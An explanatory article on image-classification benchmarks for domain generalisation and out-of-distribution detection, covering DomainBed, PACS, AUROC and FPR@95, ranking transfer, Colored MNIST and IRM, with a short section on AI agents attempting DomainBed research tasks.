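# Benchmark suites for domain generalisation and out-of-distribution detection, and what simple image tasks can show

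## Two problems and how a suite compares methods for them

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Its makers usually assume that later pictures will come from the same source as those examples. Data from that source is in-distribution (ID), and all other data is out-of-distribution (OOD). Two research fields deal with OOD data. Domain generalisation aims to keep predictions correct on kinds of data that were absent from training, while OOD detection aims to flag inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes. Both fields have produced dozens of methods, which researchers compare using benchmark suites. A suite is a fixed set of datasets, methods, tuning rules and scores that lets researchers test all the methods under the same conditions.

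Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of animals into cats, dogs, cows and horses. If it is given a pencil sketch of a horse, the right answer is still "horse", and a classifier that generalises well will return it. If it is given a photograph of a car, none of the four labels is right, but an ordinary classifier returns one anyway, often with high confidence, so it needs a detector to flag the picture as outside its four classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which presents the current version of the main detection suite, uses nearly the same example to define "out-of-distribution" (OOD). A car is OOD for a dataset of animals because a car together with its label has zero probability there.

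The usual definitions for domain generalisation come from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021), which introduced the suite DomainBed. A domain is one source or setting of data, such as sketches, one hospital or one camera. Formally, it is a probability distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. A method receives labelled examples from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and has to predict well on another, such as sketches. It gets no data from that last domain, not even unlabelled pictures. It can succeed only if something stays constant across domains, and methods differ in what they assume that is.

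The baseline in all these comparisons is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training under a formal name. ERM pools the examples from all training domains, ignores where each came from, and looks for the classifier f with the smallest average error

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how wrong the prediction for example i is. A specialised method has to beat this to earn its extra machinery.

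There is good reason to expect that other methods can beat ERM, because ERM minimises average error on the training data regardless of which features the classifier uses. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by position. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, is called a shortcut, or spurious correlation. The animal classifier could use grass as a shortcut, since most photographed cows stand on it, and Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that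 fail on a cow at the beach.

Most classifiers in these suites are pretrained, meaning they were first trained on a large general dataset, and the benchmark's own training data only adjusts them. For years the standard source was ImageNet, whose usual version holds about 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 classes. DomainBed starts from an ImageNet-trained network called ResNet-50 for everything except its handwritten digits, and *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) still follows that practice. The newer alternative is to pretrain on captioned web images, as OpenAI did with CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions. The web contains many captioned sketches of horses, so sketches may not be an unseen domain for such a model, even when the suite withholds its own sketches from training.

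### What can change between training and use

A sketched horse looks unlike any photograph, but it is still a horse. Researchers call this kind of change covariate shift. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines it as a change in the distribution of images between training and test, P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), with the label for a given image staying the same, P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x).

In other cases nothing looks new and only the pairings change. For example, cows stand on grass and horses on sand in the training pictures, and the test pictures swap the backgrounds. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this case from the sketches. It considers only features that do not determine the label, such as background, colour or drawing style. Let p(z) be the probability of such a feature z in training and q(z) its probability in the test data. If one of the two is zero, the feature is new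 or has vanished, and it contributes to diversity shift. If both are above zero but the feature goes with different labels, p(y|z) ≠ q(y|z), it contributes to correlation shift. Sketches held out from photographs and paintings are mostly diversity shift. The textbook example of correlation shift is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green whose colour predicts the label in training, with the link reversed at test time. A shortcut is far more dangerous under correlation shift. The rule "grass means cow" gives systematically wrong answers when the backgrounds are swapped, whereas it does not apply to a sketch on a white page.

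The car, by contrast, belongs to a new class. *ImageNet-OOD* calls this semantic shift, meaning that the training labels and test labels do not overlap. Better generalisation cannot help, because the correct label is not among those the model can choose.

Looks and classes can change independently. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as two separate axes, and a sketch of a car differs from the training data on both. For such mixed cases, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, want a classifier that flags new classes and stays robust to new looks, which makes the two research problems complementary. By that standard, a detector that flags the sketched horse is wrong. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as medical imaging, where an operator may prefer to reject any scan that departs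 from the training data, whatever it shows. The same behaviour can therefore be an error in one application and desirable in another, so a suite's designers have to choose one interpretation before they can score methods.

### From datasets to a ranking

Suppose a suite compares ten domain generalisation methods with ERM. Its makers first choose datasets with several domains. PACS, one of the most common, shows the same seven classes as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The makers then hide one domain, train every method on the other three and measure OOD accuracy, the share of correct predictions on the hidden domain. (Despite its name, OOD accuracy does not measure OOD detection.) They repeat this until each domain has been hidden once.

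Every method has settings that somebody must choose, such as how fast it learns or how strongly it enforces whatever it tries to keep constant across domains. If one team tunes its own method for weeks and runs the competitors with default settings, the result reflects the tuning effort. DomainBed therefore gives each method 20 random combinations of settings per hidden domain and picks among the resulting models by a stated rule. A fair rule cannot use labelled data from the hidden domain. Results also depend on the random starting weights and the random split of the data, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeat the entire procedure three times with every random choice made anew. For one method on PACS, which has four domains, that makes 4 × 20 × 3 = 240 trained networks. The methods are then ranked by their average results.

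*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) collects PACS results for ERM and ten other methods. Four of them, ERM, CORAL, Mixup and SagNet, are enough to show how much detail averages leave out. CORAL pushes the network's internal features towards the same mean and covariance in every domain. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and SagNet is designed to keep the network from using style.

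| Accuracy (%) on the hidden domain | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SagNet | 87.4 | 80.7 | 97.1 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| CORAL | 88.3 | 80.0 | 97.5 | 78.8 | 86.2 |
| ERM | 84.7 | 80.8 | 97.2 | 79.3 | 85.5 |
| Mixup | 86.1 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |

Each of these four methods ranks first among all eleven on exactly one domain: SagNet on sketches, CORAL on art, ERM on cartoons, and Mixup on photographs. The photographs barely affect the final order, since all eleven methods score between 96.4 and 97.6 on them, probably because ImageNet pretraining already covers photographs so well. On sketches the spread is 6.5 points, so a method's place on PACS depends heavily on how it handles drawings.

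Detection suites follow the same steps but hold out classes instead of domains. Researchers train a classifier on one dataset, then mix that dataset's test images with images from other datasets whose classes do not overlap, and each detector tries to separate the two groups. Tuning needs the same care. Several early papers chose their detectors' settings on the test images themselves. Zhang and colleagues tune on a separate set of out-of-distribution images, from classes that do not occur in the test. They train each method three times on all but their largest dataset.

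They also split the foreign images into near-OOD images, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD images, which plainly differ from them. For the animal classifier, a photograph of a fox is near and a page of handwritten numerals is far. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, they sorted the foreign datasets by content, counting other everyday objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so they classed as near the datasets on which detectors did poorly. "Near" on ImageNet therefore partly means "difficult for existing detectors", so the detectors' worse results on near-OOD images there are not an independent finding.

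### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input a score for how familiar it looks. The simplest detector uses the probability that the classifier assigns to its top answer as the score. A detector then accepts inputs that score at or above a threshold and flags the rest.

Suppose a detector gives four familiar animal photographs scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and four unfamiliar pictures scores of 0.85, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. No threshold separates the two groups perfectly. One way to grade the detector without choosing a threshold is to pair every familiar picture with every unfamiliar one and count how often the familiar one scores higher. The 0.9 is higher than all four unfamiliar scores, the 0.8 and 0.7 are each higher than three, and the 0.4 is higher than two. The familiar picture therefore scores higher in 12 of 16 pairs, or 0.75. This fraction is the area under the receiver operating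 characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept at least 95% of the familiar ones. Lower is better. With only four familiar pictures, 95% means all of them, so the threshold has to drop to 0.4. The detector then also accepts the unfamiliar pictures at 0.85 and 0.5, and the rate is 2 of 4. The same change can affect FPR@95 and AUROC differently. If the lowest-scoring animal photograph had scored 0.6, the AUROC would have risen only from 0.75 to 0.81, but the FPR@95 would have halved.

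The second score, FPR@95, depends on which inputs count as positive. The definition above uses the familiar ones, as Yang and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues use the unfamiliar ones, so their threshold has to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pictures, and the error is the share of familiar pictures flagged along with them. On the same eight numbers, that error is 3 of 4. The AUROC stays at 0.75 either way, but two papers can correctly report different FPR@95 values for the same detector.

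### What might carry over to another task

These comparisons measure methods on the suite's own datasets. Whether the findings hold elsewhere is a question of external validity, which *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* calls understudied. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) distinguish two inferences. The first is from a score on some test images to the expected score on more images from the same source. It requires that the test images are a large random sample and that the model was not fitted to them. The second is from one benchmark to another, which also requires evidence that performance holds up across related tasks and data, and that one metric is informative about others.

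Hiding the sketches tests whether a classifier copes with sketches, not whether CORAL, having helped with sketches, will also help with a new hospital's scanner. The name "domain generalisation" makes these two questions easy to confuse. In the first version of their paper, from 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raised a related doubt about their own datasets. They suggested that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label a few, so perhaps the field should work on hospitals and cities instead.

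A claim that results carry over from a simple task to a harder one is clearer if it specifies whether it means the absolute scores, the gain over ERM or the order of the methods. Suppose ERM reaches 85% on a simple task, method A 87% and method B 86%. If the three reach 60.0%, 60.2% and 60.1% on a harder task, the scores are much lower and the order is unchanged, but the gain over ERM, which was the reason to prefer A, has almost disappeared. If they instead reach 60%, 62% and 63%, both methods still beat ERM by a useful margin, and only the order of A and B has changed. The second outcome would satisfy someone deciding whether to use specialised methods at all, but not someone choosing between A and B.

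Kendall's τ is a standard measure of ranking transfer, meaning that the order of methods on one task holds on another. It equals 1 minus twice the share of method pairs whose order differs, so identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. In the flipped example, one of the three pairs changes order, so τ is 1/3. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, estimates that two independent collections of 54 datasets each (DomainBed has seven) would produce rankings with a τ of about 0.86, with 7% of method pairs in a different order.

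In ordinary image classification, the ranking of models has largely stayed the same when the dataset changes. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt ImageNet's test set using the original procedure. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, accuracy fell by 11% to 14% but the rankings held. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset of ImageNet's size that was meant to differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the key network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet, and their relative improvements over earlier designs were strongly correlated across the two datasets. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* concludes that rankings, not scores, are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

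That is encouraging, but the ImageNet designs differed widely in accuracy to begin with. The best reported error rate on the ImageNet challenge fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and differences that large are hard to reverse. The eleven PACS averages span 3.7 points, and the top two are 0.1 points apart, so new random seeds might swap them even on the same task.

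## DomainBed: fourteen methods against ordinary training

By 2020 researchers had spent a decade inventing domain generalisation methods, but it was hard to tell which of them worked. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed a hundred articles and found that the datasets, networks and tuning rules differed between them. Some articles did not explain how the settings were chosen, so the researchers may have used the test data. For DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz implemented thirteen of the methods alongside ERM and ran all fourteen under the same conditions.

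The results for Representation Self-Challenging (RSC), which repeatedly switches off the features a network relies on most, show why this was worth doing. Its published average on PACS was 87.8%, the highest in the review. In DomainBed it reached 85.2%, slightly below ERM at 85.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not treat such results as refutations, since a better implementation might score higher. But the published figures alone could not show how much of RSC's lead came from the method.

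### The seven datasets

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | three different links between a digit's colour and its label | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | six angles of rotation, from 0° to 75° | 70,000 | 10 |
| PACS | art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | four collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| OfficeHome | art, clip art, product pictures, everyday photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
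| TerraIncognita | wildlife cameras at four locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

The two MNIST datasets are synthetic, so the features that will carry over to new domains are known in advance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore ruled out methods that use this knowledge, such as training on artificially rotated digits. On the other five datasets, they trained on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images, as a practitioner would. They also corrected Rotated MNIST, because the usual version showed the same 1,000 digits at every angle, so each test digit had already appeared in training at another angle.

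### What each family of methods tries to do

A classifier network has two parts. The featuriser φ turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer w turns the features into a label. Most of the thirteen methods add a condition on φ.

The largest family tries to make the features look statistically alike in every training domain. CORAL is its simplest member. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, designed it for a slightly easier problem called domain adaptation, in which the method may see unlabelled images from the target domain. Let C_S and C_T be the covariance matrices of the d features in the source domain and the target domain. A covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The CORAL penalty is

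ℓ_CORAL = (1/4d²) ‖C_S − C_T‖²_F,

where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries. If there are two features, and C_S has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it while C_T has 1 and 0, then all four entries differ by 1 and the penalty is 4/16 = 0.25. Training minimises

ℓ = ℓ_class + λ ℓ_CORAL,

where ℓ_class is the ordinary classification loss on labelled source images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (If the designer applies the penalty to several layers, each layer adds its own term.) The penalty would be useless alone, because a network can bring it to zero by mapping every image to the same point. The classification loss alone has the opposite problem. When Sun and Saenko trained on Amazon product pictures without the penalty and used webcam pictures as the target, the distance between the two covariances ended up at least 100 times larger than with it.

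In domain generalisation the target is hidden, so CORAL can only align the training domains with one another. The version in DomainBed also matches the feature means. With means μ and covariances C for each training domain, its full objective is, up to scaling constants,

(average classification loss) + γ · (average over pairs i, j of ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖Cᵢ − Cⱼ‖²_F).

This aligns photographs with paintings and cartoons in the hope that sketches will also align, but the objective doesn't guarantee it.

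MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) compares the feature distributions using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two feature vectors are. It can detect differences that means and covariances miss. DANN (domain-adversarial neural networks) trains a second network to predict the domain from the features, while φ is trained to make those predictions fail. Matching the distributions completely can do harm if cows are common in one domain and rare in another, because the features should then differ. CDANN, a variant of DANN, matches the features within each class instead.

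Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) lets the feature distributions differ but requires that the best final layer be the same in every domain. Suppose grass lies behind 90% of the cows in one domain and 70% in another. The best weight on grass then differs between domains, so a featuriser that keeps grass violates the condition, while one that keeps only the animal's shape can satisfy it. The condition is difficult to optimise, so VREx approximates it by adding a penalty on the variance of the domains' average errors, which discourages the classifier from doing well in one training domain and badly in another.

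Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) gradually shifts weight towards the domains with the highest loss during training. At every step it multiplies the weight q_d of domain d by exp(η ℓ_d), where ℓ_d is the current loss on that domain and η is a small constant, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Training minimises the weighted loss Σ q_d ℓ_d.

Mixup blends images from different domains and blends their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70% photographed dog and 30% painted horse gets the label 0.7 dog and 0.3 horse. MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalisation) simulates generalising to a new domain during training. It takes a trial step on some of the training domains, measures the error on the others, and adjusts the network so that such steps help there as well. Of the remaining methods, MTL and ARM give the classifier a summary of the domain an image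 came from, and SagNet randomises style.

### Choosing a model when the test domain is hidden

The full comparison required training 58,000 networks, with 20 random settings for each method and hidden domain, all repeated three times. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz split each domain 80/20, using the larger part for training or final scoring and the smaller part for choosing among the 20 settings. Trying 100 settings instead of 20 did not improve ERM's average on PACS, which was 85.2% with 100 and 85.5% with 20.

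Choosing among the candidates is less straightforward. If sketches are the hidden domain, a researcher has no sketches to test the candidates on and has to assume something about how sketches relate to the other domains. DomainBed offers three rules for choosing.

Training-domain validation picks the candidate with the highest accuracy on held-out photographs, paintings and cartoons. This makes sense if sketches follow a similar distribution. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains three networks for every setting, each on two of the three training domains, and tests each network on the domain left out. It then trains a new network on all three domains, using the setting with the best average accuracy. This assumes that all four domains are drawn from a wider population of domains, so that accuracy on unseen cartoons is evidence about accuracy on unseen sketches.

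Oracle selection picks the candidate that does best on labelled sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it for reference but say it is not a valid way to benchmark. They limit it to one evaluation of each network, at the end of training, because with unlimited access a researcher could train on the sketches. Oracle scores can therefore be too low, since the other selection rules allow early stopping and oracle selection does not.

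"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" concludes that a method published without a rule for model selection is incomplete. Both the method and the rule depend on a guess about what stays constant across domains.

### The results, and the one-point claim

The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The second column of figures leaves out the two MNIST datasets.

| Method | Training-domain rule | Same rule, no MNIST | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
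|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 67.5 | 64.6 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| SagNet | 67.2 | 64.2 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| Mixup | 66.7 | 63.4 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.7 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| **ERM** | **66.6** | **63.3** | **63.2** | **68.7** |
| MTL | 66.2 | 62.9 | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| DANN | 66.1 | 62.6 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| ARM | 66.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 | 68.1 |
| RSC | 66.1 | 62.7 | 62.7 | 68.2 |
| CDANN | 65.6 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
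| VREx | 65.6 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 60.7 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| MMD | 63.3 | 58.8 | 60.7 | 66.9 |

These figures are from the 2021 conference paper. The July 2020 preprint had nine methods and somewhat different numbers. For instance, ERM's average on OfficeHome was 67.5 in the preprint and 66.5 in the conference paper.

The best-known finding, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state for every selection rule, is that no method beats ERM by more than one point. This is wrong as worded, because in their own table CORAL beats ERM by 1.8 points on average (65.0 to 63.2) under leave-one-domain-out validation. The exception is weak evidence for CORAL, though. The largest part of the gap comes from TerraIncognita, where CORAL is 4.9 points ahead but ERM's score at one camera location has a standard error of 5.6 points. The next largest part comes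 from Colored MNIST, where results under this rule are also noisy.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant at the 5% level. CORAL's improvement under the training-domain rule must have been close. If the errors on different datasets are independent, the published standard errors imply an error of about 0.3 points on CORAL's lead of 0.9, which puts the lead near the significance threshold for three repetitions. On OfficeHome alone, CORAL leads by 2.2 points, about five times the standard error of the difference. But thirteen methods on seven datasets make 91 such comparisons, and a few will show large leads by chance. CORAL probably has a small real advantage on some of these datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz advise practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL.

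The scores cluster around ERM's partly because many of the methods are ERM plus a penalty, and the random search includes settings that make the penalty very weak. A method that does harm at full strength can still finish near ERM if the selection rule selects one of these settings, so a tie with ERM in this table does not show that the method's idea is harmless.

### What an average over seven datasets hides

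Under the training-domain rule, CORAL's lead over ERM is 0.0 points on both Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, 1.3 on VLCS, 0.7 on PACS, 2.2 on OfficeHome, 1.5 on TerraIncognita and 0.6 on DomainNet. The average lead is 0.9 points across all seven datasets and about 1.3 without the two MNIST datasets. Nearly all methods tie on those two, so including them shrinks the average differences by two sevenths. Whether a method meets a one-point threshold therefore depends partly on how many such ties the suite contains.

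Removing the ties widens the gap but doesn't strengthen the evidence, because the standard error grows in the same proportion and the ratio of the gap to the standard error stays at about 2.8. The benefit does look larger, which matters to someone deciding whether CORAL is worth using.

The ranking also depends on which datasets are averaged. ARM scores 56.2 on Colored MNIST, where every other method scores between 51.4 and 52.1. It ties for seventh place with that dataset included, but is eleventh without the MNIST sets. VREx is a point below ERM overall because it loses 7.3 points on DomainNet. On the other six datasets it averages 70.9 and ERM 70.8. MMD's last place has a similar cause. Its DomainNet score is 23.4 with a standard error of 9.5, which suggests that training failed outright in some repetitions. A reader choosing a method could reasonably discount those failures unless their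 dataset is about as large as DomainNet, which has 345 classes and half a million images.

ERM's 51.5 on Colored MNIST is the average of its scores on three domains, 71.7, 72.9 and 10.0. The 10.0 comes from the domain in which the link between colour and label is reversed, and no method scores above 10.5 there under the training-domain rule. The selection rule partly explains these low scores. Under the oracle, IRM reaches 58.5 on that domain and ERM 28.7, so IRM's 20 candidates included networks that relied much less on colour. The training-domain rule did not select them because colour predicts the label well in the training domains, where networks that use it score higher.

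Leave-one-domain-out validation also fails on Colored MNIST, but for a different reason. With this method, ERM's overall average drops from 66.6 to 63.2, and well over half of the drop comes from Colored MNIST, where accuracy falls from 51.5 to 36.7. On the five real datasets the drop is only 1.7 points. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so with one hidden for testing and another left out for validation, the network trains on a single domain, often with the opposite colour rule to the validation domain. When the rules are opposite, a network that has learned nothing gets 50% in validation and beats one that has learned the colours. The method therefore probably favours settings under which the network barely learns, which would explain why ERM scores almost exactly 50% on two of the three hidden domains.

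Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz take the higher oracle scores as a sign that better selection rules could be found. For ERM, the oracle adds 2.1 points on average, but 90% of that gain comes from Colored MNIST and TerraIncognita. On the other five datasets, the ordinary selection rule does about as well as the oracle.

### The size of the network matters more than the method

Much of the earlier work used ResNet-18, a smaller version of the 50-layer ResNet-50. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained ERM with both and report in their text that the larger network raised the average by 3.7 points. That figure again includes the MNIST datasets, which use a separate small network in either case. On the five real datasets, with the standard image alterations, ERM averages 58.0 with ResNet-18 and 63.3 with ResNet-50. This gain of 5.3 points is about four times CORAL's lead over ERM on the same datasets.

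The choice of network also explains part of ERM's lead over earlier work. On the four datasets with published results, tuned ERM averaged 81.9 and the best published competitor on each dataset averaged 81.6, but some of those competitors had used ResNet-18. The comparison still establishes that earlier papers had compared their methods with a weak baseline.

Among networks pretrained on ImageNet, performance on unseen domains does not depend mainly on ImageNet accuracy, at least among networks of the same size. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had guessed that it did. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) tested four versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their pretraining. The standard version has 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 66.6% on unseen domains. A version with 80.4% on ImageNet averaged only 62.3% on unseen domains, and the version that did best there, averaging 68.4%,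 had 79.0% on ImageNet.

### The authors' own doubts

The finding about ERM is a negative claim, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that nobody can prove such a claim in general. They showed that these thirteen methods did not improve much on ERM when tested on these datasets with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's implementation and search ranges. The result may not apply to other problems.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" also asks whether some of the tasks are possible at all, such as classifying cartoons after training only on photographs. No one knows the best achievable accuracy on a hidden domain. All fourteen methods score between 42% and 49% on TerraIncognita, which could be near the ceiling or far below it. Ties between methods can therefore have different causes. On Rotated MNIST, every method gets about 98%, which leaves almost no room for improvement. On DomainNet, much higher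 accuracy may be possible but beyond the reach of all the methods tested.

Finally, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question the whole enterprise of domain generalisation, because data from the training domains cannot confirm that a method's assumption will hold in the next one. They compare such an assumption to a scientific theory, which can survive tests but never be proved. If they are right, we should not expect one method to be best on all seven datasets, because different datasets may reward different assumptions.

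### Stronger baselines

DomainBed made well-tuned ERM the standard baseline, which Teterwak and colleagues then improved. They noticed that DomainBed tunes the learning rate, batch size and similar settings but leaves other parts of ordinary training fixed. Their version, ERM++, still minimises average error and adds no penalty for differences between domains. It trains the network until accuracy on held-back data stops improving, then retrains it on all the data, including the held-back part. It also starts from better pretrained weights, trains the new final layer briefly before the rest, and uses the average of the network's weights over the course of training.

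With ResNet-50, ERM++ averages 68.9% on the five real datasets, against 64.2% for ERM in the same comparison. Averaging the weights matters most. Without it the score falls to 65.9, and on PACS from 89.8 to 72.3, though on VLCS it rises slightly. With the old pretrained weights ERM++ still reaches 67.6, so better pretraining accounts for only part of the gain. (Pretraining on web images raises the scores much further, but there the method is hard to separate from the pretraining data.)

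The strongest earlier results were 68.1, for a combination of MIRO and SWAD, and 68.0, for DiWA. MIRO keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network, while SWAD and DiWA average network weights. ERM++ beats them only when it retrains on the held-back data, and scores 67.7 without this step. Teterwak and colleagues argue that the step is fair because the other methods also use the held-back labels, for tuning. This is reasonable, but it means that the lead over the best specialised methods reflects how ERM++ uses its data as much as how it learns. ERM++ has a clearer advantage in training computation, since a shorter version scores 68.4 with about a fifteenth of what DiWA uses.

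Adding DiWA improves ERM by 3.8 points but the stronger baseline, ERM++, by only 0.4. Adding MIRO improves ERM by 1.7 points and ERM++ by 0.5. Better ordinary training also provides much of what these methods contributed, so for anyone applying a method to a new task, its gain over a weak baseline is a poor guide to its gain over a strong one.

The ERM baseline had also risen before ERM++ changed anything. ERM's score of 64.2 in this comparison comes from a later run than DomainBed's 63.3, with most of the difference on DomainNet. The CORAL scores are still the old ones from DomainBed, so CORAL leads by 0.3 points instead of 1.3. When ERM and CORAL are each combined with SWAD, CORAL leads by 0.4.

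### DomainBed as a research task for AI agents

In 2025 researchers also began using DomainBed to test whether AI agents can do machine learning research. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) give agents built on language models the DomainBed code, with ERM on Colored MNIST as the starting point, and ask them to improve accuracy on the hidden domain. An agent proposes a change, edits the code, runs the experiment and uses the result to decide what to try next, for up to 100 steps.

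ERM started at 22.5%. Two agents, The AI Scientist running on GPT-5 and Claude Code running on Opus 4.1, reached 50.4%, while a third, AIDE, made no progress with either of the language models it used. The task has two classes, so a coin flip would also score about 50%. The first two agents had the same score to four decimal places, 0.5036, as one would expect if each had produced a classifier that always gives the same answer. A classifier could reach 75% from the shape of the digit alone. Zou and colleagues also chose the best result of three rounds by its score on the test set, which amounts to oracle selection without the limits that DomainBed places on it.

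A later and larger version of the benchmark, which Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) present in a separate paper, fixed the selection problem. Six agents, all running on GPT-5.4, saw only validation scores while they worked, and the test came once at the end. The study also added OfficeHome, so it offers a small check on ranking transfer from a synthetic task to a realistic one. On Colored MNIST the best agent, a newer version of The AI Scientist, gained 24.5 points on average over a baseline of 28.7%, which again puts it near the level of a coin flip. On OfficeHome the same agent was best with a gain of 1.4 points. (The OfficeHome baseline was 86.3%, so these scores are not comparable with DomainBed's.)

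The six agents ranked almost the same on both tasks, with only one of the 15 pairs changing places (Kendall's τ = 0.87). This agreement may be partly luck, because the gains on OfficeHome were between 0.5 and 1.4 points and those on Colored MNIST varied widely from round to round. The ranking also did not hold across the full benchmark of 18 tasks. Autoresearch, an agent that keeps a change only if the validation score improves, came last on both DomainBed tasks but nearly tied for first overall.

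## Colored MNIST and OoD-Bench: method rankings depend on the kind of shift

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the domain changes how images relate to their labels in Colored MNIST, but probably changes only what the images look like in DomainBed's other six datasets. DomainBed's averages are therefore weak evidence of how well a method handles a shortcut whose correlation with the label reverses, which is the problem IRM was meant to solve.

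### Building a shortcut into handwritten digits

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues designed Colored MNIST in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) so that ordinary training would fail on it. They label greyscale images of the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and those of 5 to 9 as 1, then flip the labels of a random quarter of the images. They colour each image by its resulting label, green for 0 and red for 1, but give a random share of the images the wrong colour. That share is 10% in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

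A classifier that uses only colour is right whenever the colour agrees with the label, while one that uses only shape and recognises every digit is right whenever the label was not flipped.

| Accuracy (%) | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Shape only | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Combining colour and shape gives no higher accuracy on the training domains than following colour alone. In the second training domain, colour is right and shape wrong for 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of the images, while shape is right and colour wrong for 0.2 × 0.75 = 15%. Colour is therefore the better guess when the two disagree, and the gap is wider in the first domain.

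Training-domain validation also selects the colour classifier, because it scores about 85% on held-out images from the two training domains, while the shape classifier scores 75%. A larger validation set only makes this selection more certain.

The design depends on the flipped labels, because without them shape would predict the label perfectly and beat colour in training too. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two students, who agree that ERM is especially useful when some classifier can reach zero error in every domain. The flipped labels make that impossible in Colored MNIST.

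DomainBed hides each of the three domains in turn, which weakens the test. If it hides the 90% domain, the network trains on domains where colour agrees with the label 80% and 10% of the time, or 45% on average. Colour is then nearly useless and ordinary training learns shape. A perfect learner of this kind would score 75, 75 and 10, an average of 53.3, and ERM's 51.5 is close to that. (ARM scores 82.0 with the 90% domain hidden, above the limit for shape alone. Its summary of a batch of images probably reveals whether colour and shape tend to agree there.)

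### What IRM minimises

Let R_e(w∘φ) be the average loss in training domain e of a network with featuriser φ and final layer w. IRM solves

min over φ, w of Σ_e R_e(w∘φ), subject to w ∈ argmin_v R_e(v∘φ) for every training domain e.

The sum is the ordinary training loss, and the condition is IRM's requirement that one final layer be the best for every domain. Checking it exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for each domain at every step, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They fix w at the number 1 and measure how steeply each domain's loss would change if w moved:

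min over φ of Σ_e [ R_e(φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w·φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

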